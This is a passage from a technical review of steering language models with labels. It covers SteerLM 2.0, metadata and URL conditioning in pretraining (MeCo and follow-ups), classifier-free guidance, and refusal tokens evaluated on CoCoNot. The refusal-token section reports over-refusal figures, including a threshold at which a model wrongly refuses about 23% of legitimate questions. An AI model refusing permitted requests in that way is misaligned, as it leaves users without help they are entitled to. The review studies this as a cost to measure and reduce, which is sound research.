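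$$w_i = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_i)\, p(y_i \mid x)}{q_0(y_i \mid x, v)}.$$

A response gets a large weight if it fits the label well, and a smaller one if $q_0$ already produces it more often than the model without labels does. The program divides the weights by their sum to get $\bar w_i$. It does the same with the ratios $b_i = q_\theta(y_i \mid x, v)/q_0(y_i \mid x, v)$, which measure how far the model has moved since the start, and gets $\bar b_i$. The gradient of the loss is then approximately

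$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\bar w_i - \bar b_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x, v).$$

Subtracting $\bar b_i$ makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own responses.

Suppose the original SteerLM model and the model without labels each consider responses A and B equally likely. The attribute prediction model gives the requested ratings a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Training starts with $q_\theta = q_0$, so both values of $\bar b_i$ are 0.5. Subtracting these from the weights gives +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, so the update makes A more likely and B less likely. The updates stop when A is three times as likely as B. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples has no term that directly lowers B's probability.

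Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and ran the procedure twice. In theory, the training should cover many combinations of ratings, but they used only one, with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. With a single target, SteerLM 2.0 serves much the same purpose as RLHF. They did not measure whether responses earned the requested ratings at any setting, so the criticism that prompted the method remains untested.

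They compared the methods on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT-Bench, whose questions often contain several requirements. Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so it is the least independent of the four tests. SteerLM 2.0 scored below plain fine-tuning on the other three. These include AlpacaEval, which consists mostly of simple requests and corrects for response length, and Arena Hard. Over half of Arena Hard consists of difficult programming problems, and the gap there is well within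 the margin of error.

Adding labels helped much more when the training responses varied in quality. With OpenAssistant's uneven responses, labels raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. With a newer dataset, written mostly by a strong language model, they raised it only from 7.96 to 8.17. Labels help a model tell good responses from bad ones, so they add less when nearly all the responses are good.

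The ratings also limit how precisely a user can steer. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses, each rated by at least three people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters agreed at 0.79 on helpfulness but only 0.43 on coherence and complexity. A model can't learn a finer scale than the one its raters share. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so few responses in the data are high on one and low on the other. A user could set the two separately, but the model would have trained on few such examples.

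By then, NVIDIA was also using the ratings to train reward models for DPO and PPO. It trained its Llama-Nemotron models (2025) with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and kept a much simpler control, a line in the system prompt that turns detailed reasoning on or off.

### Words and data sources as labels

SteerLM's labels are numbers, but words may be easier for a language model to use. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label each response with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds, each time on responses it had written. For comparison, they also translated the phrases into SteerLM-style labels such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`.

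With the phrases, the number of harmless and very helpful responses rose by 49%. With the numerical labels, the model became less harmful partly by becoming less helpful, for instance by giving unrelated answers. Its perplexity also became very high. When a user asked about a prank with a shampoo bottle, the model's output included three claims that the user's sister was not a living person.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues used their own version of SteerLM, which differed from the original in training as well as size. They ran 20 rounds of training on the model's own output, without a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and such a loop can amplify a small fault with each round. Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned the original mainly on existing responses, with one optional round on the model's own. Using phrases instead of numbers kept perplexity low under the same conditions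 as the 20-round version, so the numbers do seem to have raised it there. This doesn't show that the original 43-billion-parameter SteerLM had the same problem.

The researchers similarly found that words worked better than Quark's arbitrary tokens. With phrases such as "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic", 0.4% of prompts led to toxic text, compared with 1.8% for Quark on the same version of Perspective API. The same Quark model had scored 3.5% on an earlier version. But freely worded comments on each text did not improve the model's summaries. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and models learn little from inconsistent labels.

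OpenChat, a family of open chat models from 2023, used labels that took less work to produce than any of these, because nobody had to rate anything. Its developers trained on conversations that users had shared, a small part of them with GPT-4 and most with the weaker GPT-3.5. They labelled each conversation with the model it came from, as a proxy for quality, and gave the GPT-4 conversations more weight in training. They then used the GPT-4 label when generating answers. Such a label reflects only which model is better on average, so it is misleading for bad answers from GPT-4 and good ones from GPT-3.5. Users also can't request humour or brevity with it.

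### Several settings at once

SteerLM was distinctive in promising that users could combine attributes, but Dong and colleagues varied toxicity and humour separately, and the HelpSteer study did the same with complexity and verbosity. A later experiment with ordinary prompts shows what a fuller test might involve. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write at five levels of a trait, such as humour, and then added a second trait with its own level. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers scored how well the resulting order matched the requested one, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation.

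Control often weakened when the prompt set a second trait. When Llama wrote stories, its value for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36 once the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. Gemma's value for clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt added politeness. Qwen's value for humour fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, so the size of the drop depends on the model as well as the traits.

Labroo and colleagues tested prompt instructions, and a model trained on attribute labels might do better or worse. Its training data would at least contain many combinations of ratings. But real ratings tend to be correlated, as helpfulness and correctness are, so the combinations a user needs in order to separate them are rare.

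*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that, even with a single trait, steering became steadily less effective as the requested behaviour got more specific.

Researchers have also used HelpSteer's ratings to test other methods. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer's five attributes and 500 prompts to compare ways of steering a model along several attributes at once, including one that needs no training. It also reports the smallest improvement on any single attribute, which is a stricter measure than an average because an average can be high even when a method ignores one of the settings.

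## From 2024: Source labels in pretraining

CTRL was pretrained on text with source labels in front so that users could steer the model with them. From 2024, several groups tested whether such labels also help a model learn more from the same amount of text, even if prompts contain no label.

### Useful biographies among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people because it is hard to tell how many facts a model has learned from the web. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program picked these mostly at random and wrote them out in six sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li knew how many values each attribute could take, so they could measure a model's stored knowledge in bits. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

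They then mixed these useful biographies with junk. An eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. The junk looked just like the useful text, but each of its people turned up so rarely that a model could learn practically nothing about them. In some runs, they put a special token in front of every useful biography. The last column compares the useful knowledge stored with what a model stored after 100 exposures and no junk:

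| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 100% |
| With junk | 100 | 5% |
| With junk | 300 | 33% |
| With junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| With junk, token on the useful text | 100 | 50% |
| With junk, token on the useful text | 300 | 100% |

A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. Nothing in the training indicated that the marked text was worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can detect by itself which sources are rich in knowledge and learn from those first.

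Part of the effect probably arose because all the names came from the same pool of 160 million combinations, so the model could not tell from a name whether that person would appear again. Without the token, it had to treat every biography alike, and the junk kept changing the parameters that stored the useful facts. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, even without a token, so the damage evidently came from the constant supply of new facts, which the model could never finish learning.

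Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the domain name in front of every web page to get the same benefit. Their token separated useful from useless text perfectly. Domain names do so less reliably, because a site such as reddit.com contains both.

### MeCo: web domains for 90% of training

Gao and colleagues tried this on real web pages. In their method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), training has two stages:

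1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its web domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". Only the document's own tokens count towards the loss.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on plain documents. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, continues on the same schedule, so the cooldown adds no training time.

The labels need no annotation because web crawls record the address of every page. In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and tested them on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and general knowledge. Each prompt began with five solved examples (five-shot) and carried no source label.

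| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on text chosen by a quality classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| Ordinary | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Labels on a random 90% of documents | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Labels on all documents, no cooldown | 160 billion | 50.3 |

MeCo therefore used a third less text to match a model trained for longer without it. Its average gain across ten tests was one point, and half of that came from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where MeCo scored 51.2 and the ordinary model 46.0. The average gain on the other nine tests was 0.5 points, and MeCo did worse on three of them. OpenBookQA scores also fluctuate during training. The ordinary model scored 50.2 after 48 billion tokens, then did worse as training went on.

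Gao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run per setting. To estimate the noise, they ran the last 10% of the ordinary model's training three times, with different text each time, and got averages of 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. Models trained separately from the start would probably differ more, because these three shared most of their training.

The consistency of the gains is better evidence. MeCo scored 0.2 to 1.0 points higher at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and 0.8 and 1.1 points higher on two other collections of web text. If labels made no difference, all six comparisons would favour them only one time in 64.

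The labels did not improve the model's predictions of plain text, and any gains appeared only in its answers to questions. MeCo's perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training on the same amount of text and 12.9 for the longer run.

### Labels without meaning

Gao and colleagues then replaced every domain with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org might become 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The average score stayed at 56.7. The string does not describe Wikipedia, but it is the same on every Wikipedia page. A label can therefore speed up learning just by showing which documents belong together, and the model can learn from the documents what they have in common. The token in the biography experiment also had no meaning at first.

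The size of the groups does seem to matter. Labelling pages with only the ending of the domain, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2, and labelling only the most common domains also scored slightly below the full method. Full page addresses scored 56.8. Short topics written by a larger language model, such as "technology leader biography", scored 56.6, so the groups don't have to be based on sources. But writing the topics took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the model.

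Gao and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The model may learn which groups are most useful and give them priority, as in the biography experiment. Or the labels may help it organise what it learns, without any judgement of quality. Random strings would work as labels under either explanation, so the test can't show which is right.

For steering, however, the wording of a label does matter. Users can make up an address for a quiz site to get quiz-like text. With random labels, they would be limited to a list of known codes, because the model wouldn't connect a new random string with quizzes.

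### Steering after the cooldown

MeCo's cooldown teaches the model to work without labels, but the model still responds to them. Gao and colleagues tested this with zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved examples. They compared the address of a trivia site with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts:

| Label | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
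| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |

On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the choice of address changed the score by 7.3 points. Most of this was a gain from the trivia site's address, as the 4chan address lowered the score by only 1.1 points.

Solved examples and labels both indicate that the text is a quiz, so a label adds less to a prompt that already includes five examples. With five examples and no label, the model scored 63.8 on CommonsenseQA, more than it scored with the trivia address and no examples. Gao and colleagues designed a suitable address for each of the ten tests, using the same one for the two ARC tests. These addresses raised MeCo's five-shot average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the ordinary model's by 0.1. For OpenBookQA, the researchers used the invented quiz site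 www.factquizmaster.com, which added only 0.4 points.

To test toxicity, Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 short texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier that Korbak and colleagues had used for their "good" and "bad" labels. Starting the text with en.wikipedia.org reduced MeCo's average toxicity several-fold. It also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, presumably because web addresses occur within ordinary web pages, but the reduction was smaller.

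The model generated the texts with only the label as a prompt, which makes steering easy. CTRL's Wikipedia code also produced clearly less toxic text without a prompt, but most of the advantage disappeared once the model had to continue half a sentence from the web. The same could happen with MeCo.

### A test with artificial grammars

MeCo's gains varied from test to test, and its perplexity didn't improve at all. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, looked for the reason in artificial text whose hidden source they controlled completely. They generated it with context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several others, whatever stands next to it. In a grammar of English, "sentence" might become "subject" and "predicate", and "subject" might then become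 "the" and "dog". The experiment used abstract symbols and went as follows:

1. A program starts with a single symbol and applies five rounds of replacement. Each symbol becomes two or three new ones, so the finished text has between 32 and 243 symbols.
2. In each round, the program uses one of two sets of rules, chosen at random for each text. Five such choices give $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The grammar is the text's hidden source, and a label of five tokens records the choices.
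3. A model with 12 layers trains on these texts. Half of them carry the first one, three or all five tokens of the label, and the other half carry blanks. A comparison model sees only blanks. As in MeCo, the label doesn't count towards the loss.
4. In the test, every model gets the opening of a text without a label and has to complete it. A program then checks whether some combination of the rules could have produced the result.

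The share of correct texts depended on the length of the opening:

| Label tokens in training | Opening of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After five symbols, the models trained with three or five label tokens almost always failed. After 25 symbols, the models trained with one or three label tokens did better than the model without labels. The model trained with all five had caught up with the one without labels but had no clear advantage over it, so more detailed labels are not always better.

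To test whether the models had inferred the hidden grammar, Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict it from the models' internal activations, a technique called probing. After five symbols, the classifiers did little better than chance for the models trained with three or five label tokens, but clearly better for the model trained without labels. Most of the difference had disappeared by 50 to 100 symbols.

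The explanation rests on the formula from the example with the forum and the encyclopaedia. If $x$ is the opening, $y$ the rest of the text and $j$ the label, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x).$$

The first factor describes how each source continues a text, and the second is the probability of each source given the opening. A model trained without labels has to learn both from every text. A label identifies the source, so the model learns only the first factor from labelled text. It becomes better at writing like each source and worse at recognising the source from a few words.

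In the earlier example, the correct probability for the slang word fell from 0.272 to 0.076 when the prompt sounded like an encyclopaedia. A model that doesn't detect this style still weights the sources by their overall shares and predicts 0.272. But after a whole page of encyclopaedia text, even a model that is poor at recognising sources will get the weights nearly right, and it can then benefit from its extra training on each source.

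The collapse from 81% to 0% probably exaggerates the effect. Without labels, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well, even at the fifth position, where their losses agreed to within 0.0001, so the texts they generate shouldn't differ so much. The reason may be that each trained model always completed the same opening in the same way, as happens with greedy decoding. With an opening of one symbol, three of the models averaged zero and the fourth averaged 20% with a spread of 40 points, as if one of five training runs had always succeeded and the other four never had. There are few different openings of one or five symbols, so a handful of completions would decide the score, and a tiny difference in probability could turn a correct completion into a wrong one. The probing results don't depend on how the models generate text, and they show the same weakness with short openings.

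### Why the cooldown helps

Without a cooldown, the MeCo model trained only on labeled documents, so it had no practice inferring the source from the text. The cooldown removes the labels, and the model must then make that inference. By then, it has already learned how text differs between sources, which may be why 10% of the training is enough.

Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and blank texts throughout and used no cooldown, so their study supports this account only indirectly. Gao and colleagues' other tests fit it fairly well. A 20% cooldown scored 56.8, about the same as a 10% cooldown, but a 30% cooldown scored only 56.2. A longer cooldown leaves less time for labelled training, which produces the benefit. Mixing 10% of plain documents into the whole run also prevented the collapse and scored only 0.3 points below MeCo.

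The account doesn't fully explain the fall to 50.3. Two of the ten tests made up about three quarters of the loss: CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2 and ARC-Challenge from 42.7 to 28.8. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 5.8 points. Every prompt contained five solved examples, which should have given the model plenty of clues about the type of text. Part of the loss may come from something more specific, such as the format of certain questions.

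### Which labels speed up learning?

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared three kinds of label on real text: the full web address, a whole-number quality score, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format, such as a knowledge article about health. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Two new tokens marked the beginning and end of each label. Instead of using a cooldown, they left the label empty in 10% of the documents throughout training, so that every saved version of the model could work without one.

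Only the web address helped. With it, the model matched the ordinary model's five-shot average after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. At the end of training, its five-shot average over nine tests was 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without solved examples, the averages were practically the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. This is as we would expect from the grammar study, since five solved examples give the model far more text from which to recognise the source. The 40% reduction in training tokens therefore applies only to long prompts. MeCo's main results also came from five-shot tests.

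Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo, but its five-shot average was 46.7, the same as with ordinary training. They suggest that the different data, model or test software might be responsible. Their highest learning rate was also only a tenth of the one Gao and colleagues had used for models of this size. The failure matters because they tested the complete recipe, including its cooldown, and both groups relied on single runs. Still, both groups found a gain of about one point from adding web addresses as plain text, though they added them in different ways.

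*URLs Help, Topics Guide* thus contradicts the earlier finding that topics work as well as addresses. A follow-up from the same laboratory, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, resolves part of the conflict. The topics in the MeCo experiment were free descriptions by a language model, with no fixed list, while the first comparison had used 24 topics and 24 formats. The follow-up tried finer labels with the same model and data. Quality scores now ran from 25 to 50 instead of from 3 to 5, and a language model described the topic and format in its own words. The researchers also tested labels placed after the text:

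| Label | Average, label before the text | Average, label after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, finer scale | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| The same five tokens every time | 47.1 | – |

When placed before the text, both finer labels helped and neither coarse one did. The model with the finer quality scores also needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, and the one with freely worded topics needed 80 billion. This fits the MeCo result that the ending "org" was too coarse. Combining the web address with the finer quality score sped up learning at first, but the final model was no better than one without labels.

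A label after the text counts towards the loss, so the model has to predict it from the document and can't use it to predict the document. In the grammar study's terms, this trains the model to recognise the source, $p(j \mid x)$, which labels before the text don't do. The best labels after the text saved 20% of the tokens, half as much as the best labels before it.

When the quality label came after the text, three levels worked better than the finer scale. Fan and colleagues suggest that predicting the exact score took up too much of the model's capacity. Their probing results give this some support, since the model with the finer scores was slightly better at recognising quality and worse at recognising topics. But the gap between the two models' average results comes entirely from one test, Social IQA, on which the model with the finer scores did 4 points worse.

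Putting the same five tokens in front of every document raised the average by 0.4 points (last row of the table), even though the tokens carry no information about the document. The researchers found that high-quality documents drew less attention to one of the five tokens than other documents did. They conclude that the model had learned on its own to use the tokens to record quality. Whatever the reason, this gain makes it harder to attribute the 0.6-point gain from the finer labels to the information in those labels.

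The comparison is also somewhat uneven. For each model that beat ordinary training, Fan and colleagues averaged the results of three training runs with different random starting points, but for ordinary training they used the single run from the earlier paper. If that run was a poor one, all the gains in the table are too large by the same amount.

Fan and colleagues also tested which part of a web address helps most. The full address scored 47.7, the domain alone 47.2, the part after the domain 46.9, and the opening "https://" 46.6. The model's attention was highest on "https://", which is the same on nearly every page, so attention is a poor guide to usefulness here. The part after the domain often summarises the page, as "wiki/Metadata" does, and a model can improve its predictions during training by copying words from it. The researchers therefore attribute the faster fall in training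 loss with web addresses largely to copying. The test scores are better evidence of learning, because those prompts contained no address to copy from.

### Classifier-free guidance

The topics and formats from the fixed list didn't speed up learning, but Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that they could still steer the model, with some help. They used classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation that strengthens the effect of a label. The model makes two predictions for each next token $v$, one with the label $c$ and one with an empty label, and the program combines them:

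$$p'(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i}) \left( \frac{p(v \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(v \mid x_{<i})} \right)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary labelled prediction. Values above 1 amplify the label's effect. The predictions with and without the label both have to be good, so it helps that the model has trained on some text with empty labels.

The name makes sense in the light of Bayes' rule, which turns the fraction into

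$$\frac{p(v \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(v \mid x_{<i})} = \frac{p(c \mid x_{<i}, v)}{p(c \mid x_{<i})}.$$

The numerator on the right is the probability that the text, with $v$ added, belongs to $c$, which is what a classifier would estimate. The denominator is the same for every $v$, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. The formula therefore does the same as GeDi's, with $\gamma$ in place of $\omega$, but uses the labelled model itself as the classifier instead of a second model.

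The model gave the slang word a probability of 0.272 without a label and 0.02 with the label "encyclopaedia". If we treat all other words as a single word, $\gamma = 1.5$ lowers the probability to about 0.005, a quarter of the word's true probability in encyclopaedia text. As with GeDi, strong guidance produces text that is more typical of the label than real text from that source.

Fan and colleagues had their models continue 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o marked the results from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. They set $\gamma$ to 1.5. The last column is for an ordinary model that received the same labels and guidance without having trained on labels:

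| Prompts and label | No label | Label | Label with guidance | Ordinary model with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| Health, web address | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 8.12 |
| Health, top quality score | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History, topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| History, web address | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| History, top quality score | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

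The label alone hardly changed the scores, while guidance raised them in every row. Topics scored highest, which is the basis for the claim that topics guide generation. But the scores are noisy. Without a label, the ordinary model scored 7.75, 7.98 and 8.37 on the health prompts in the three comparisons, although the model and prompts should have been the same. That 0.62-point spread is larger than the lead of topics over web addresses, which is about 0.4 points. On the history prompts with the quality label, the ordinary model scored higher than the one trained on labels.

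The marks also measure how good a text is, and only one of the four criteria, relevance, comes close to measuring adherence. The published examples show the steering more directly. Fan and colleagues asked for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and gave the model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". As the guidance strength $\gamma$ increased, the text followed the label more closely and had less to do with history. At $\gamma = 1$, the model first wrote that his assassins feared his power, then discussed Roman clothing. At $\gamma = 2$, it said he was killed for his taste in makeup, and at $\gamma = 4$, for wearing too much jewellery.

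### From 8 billion to 196 billion parameters

The largest model in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens, a small amount for a model of that size. It gained 0.6 points from MeCo, as did a model with 3 billion parameters, so the benefit shows no sign of disappearing with size within that range. The comparisons covered only pretraining, so they don't show whether the advantage or the steering would survive instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

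Developers have since used the technique on at least one much larger model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun team, 2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. The team pretrained it on 17.2 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as in the main MeCo experiment, with metadata strings before the text. The release shows that developers consider labels practical at this scale. We can't tell from the model's high test scores how much the labels contributed, because it also differs from its rivals in architecture, data and later training.

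## From December 2024: Refusal tokens

How readily a chat model should refuse depends on who is using it. A company that runs a medical helpline may want the model to decline any question it can't answer reliably, while a novelist may want it to decline almost nothing. Developers normally set the refusal rate through the training data, because a model that sees more refusals in training refuses more often. Changing the rate then requires a new mix of data and another round of fine-tuning. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) controls refusals with a single token, so that a developer can change the rate after training.

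The model predicts the refusal token from the question, whereas someone has to supply SteerLM's attribute labels. The developer sets how probable the refusal token must be for the model to refuse.

### A refusal in the first token

Jain and colleagues put a new refuse token at the start of every response in the fine-tuning data that declines a request, and a new respond token at the start of every other response. They then fine-tuned the model with ordinary supervised learning. The opening token counts towards the loss, so the model learns both to predict from the question whether a refusal follows and to write text that fits the token.

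When a user asks something, the model first computes the probability of the refuse token. If this exceeds a threshold $T$, the program writes the refuse token; otherwise it writes the respond token. The model then continues from that token. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a neighbour's cat, and the refuse token has a probability of 0.2. At $T = 0.1$ the model refuses, and at $T = 0.5$ it answers.

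A developer can get the same result with a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's raw score before the softmax. Suppose that the refuse and respond tokens share all the probability between them. With raw scores $z_{\text{refuse}}$ and $z_{\text{respond}}$, the refuse token's probability exceeds $T$ exactly when

$$z_{\text{refuse}} + \ln\frac{1-T}{T} > z_{\text{respond}}.$$

A threshold of $T$ is therefore equivalent to a bias of $\ln((1-T)/T)$ if the program always picks the token with the higher score. The bias is 0 at $T = 0.5$, about 2.2 at $T = 0.1$ and about −2.2 at $T = 0.9$. In the cat example, the odds of refusing are 1 to 4. A bias of 2.2 multiplies these odds by nine, to 9 to 4, so the program picks the refuse token. If the program sampled the token instead, it would refuse only 69% of the time with this bias, whereas the threshold produces a refuse token every time.

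The same arithmetic shows why a bias can replace a new mix of training data. Raising refusals from 10% of the training responses to 50% multiplies their odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. By Bayes' rule, an ideal model's odds of refusing any given question also rise ninefold, as long as the mix of questions within each group, refused and answered, stays the same. A bias of 2.2 has the same effect without any training. Real fine-tuning will differ from this ideal because extra refusals also give the model more examples of what to refuse.

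### Five kinds of refusal

A model may have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with harm. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, sorted them into five categories and built a dataset called CoCoNot around them. Jain and colleagues gave each category its own refusal token and kept a single respond token. The categories are these, with an invented example for each:

| Category | Why the model should decline | Example |
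|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | the request leaves out something essential | "How tall is she?" |
| Indeterminate | the question has no settled answer | "Is Bach better than Mozart?" |
| Unsupported | the task exceeds the model's abilities | "What is in this photo?", put to a text-only model |
| Humanizing | the request treats the model as a person | "What did you have for breakfast?" |
| Safety | an answer could do harm | "Help me frighten my ex-wife." |

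With separate tokens, the developer can set a different threshold for each category. The program compares the probability of the most probable category token with that category's threshold. A service that helps people fill in forms could set a low threshold for incomplete requests, so that the model often asks for the missing facts, and leave the other thresholds unchanged.

Using several category tokens can also split the probability of a refusal among them. Suppose the model assigns a vague question about a future election a probability of 0.18 for "incomplete", 0.16 for "indeterminate" and 0.06 for the other three categories together. With one refuse token and a threshold of 0.2, the model would refuse, because the total probability of a refusal is 0.40. If each category has its own threshold of 0.2, the model answers, because no single token reaches that value. A threshold that suits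 a single refuse token is therefore too high for category tokens when a high probability of refusal is spread over several categories.

### The CoCoNot test

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 CoCoNot questions that a model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal. They summarised the results with the F1 score,

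$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{2R + W + M},$$

where $R$ is the number of correct refusals, $W$ the number of wrong refusals and $M$ the number of questions that the model should have refused but answered. A perfect model scores 1. Because nearly three quarters of the questions call for a refusal, a model that refused everything would already score $2000/2379 \approx 0.841$, and the results have to be read against that figure.

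Training with the token raised the score from 0.918 to 0.940, even before anyone adjusted a threshold. If about 950 of the refusals were correct in both cases, errors fell from roughly 170 to 120. The token presumably helps for the same reason labels helped SteerLM, by keeping two kinds of training response separate.

The model with category tokens scored 0.935 at first, slightly below the model with one token, and 0.946 after Jain and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of two categories. By the same estimate, this change removed about 20 errors. Choosing the categories mattered, because a single low threshold increased wrong refusals to 0.228, or about 86 of the 379 questions the model should have answered.

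The F1 score is a poor guide to whether such a threshold is acceptable. A model that made those 86 mistakes but refused all 1,000 questions it should would score 0.959, higher than any result above. For a developer whose users mostly ask reasonable questions, F1 gives those mistakes far too little weight. But the 379 questions are deliberately difficult, so a model that wrongly refuses 23% of them would probably refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

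### Questions that only look like ones to refuse

The difficult questions are contrast data, which a model should answer even though they resemble requests it should decline. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair of prompts. One asks for a guide to manipulating other people for personal gain. The other asks how to manipulate the Sorting Hat, which assigns pupils to houses in the Harry Potter books, into choosing Gryffindor.

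Without such pairs in training, "manipulate" might appear almost only before refusals, and the model could lower its loss by refusing whenever the word appears. It would then give the refuse token a high probability for both prompts. No threshold could fix this, because a threshold only divides the model's ranking of the questions at some point. Contrast data improve the ranking by forcing the model to learn what distinguishes the person from the hat, which makes later threshold changes more selective.

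Changing the threshold had little effect on humanizing requests. A change affects only questions whose probability lies between the old threshold and the new one, so few humanizing requests can have been in that range. This is plausibly because the training data contain few doubtful cases. A question about the model's breakfast is easy to recognise as humanizing, and it is hard to write a similar question that the model should answer. The categories also overlap. "Which hotel did you like best in Rome?" treats the model as a person and asks about an experience it can't have had. If the model assigns such a question to "unsupported", the humanizing threshold has no effect.

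### Whether the text follows the token

A threshold controls only the first token, so Jain and colleagues compared each token with the judge's verdict on the text that followed. Of the 1,048 responses that began with a refuse token, 1,019 (97%) were refusals. Of the 323 that began with a respond token, 277 (86%) were answers, and in the other 46 the model refused.

This asymmetry suggests that a developer can increase refusals more dependably than reduce them. A higher threshold also produces respond tokens for questions the model would otherwise have refused. These questions contain strong cues for a refusal, and the model has rarely seen them paired with a respond token, so adherence may well be lower than 86%. Alagharu and colleagues show an example in which a logit bias forced a respond token and the model wrote a refusal straight after it. They conclude that adding a bias doesn't work,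 but one prompt can't establish that. The example does show that the token, like CTRL's codes, influences the model's output without determining it.

The tokens also made the model more consistent in whether it refused (87%, compared with 81% for a model without them). A fixed threshold makes the choice of the first token deterministic, but the text after it can still vary between runs.

For a developer choosing $T$, it matters whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Suppose that answering a question the model should have refused costs nine times as much as refusing one it should have answered. If a question really has a probability $p$ of belonging to the first group, refusing is the better choice when $9p > 1 - p$, which is when $p$ exceeds 0.1. More generally, the best threshold is

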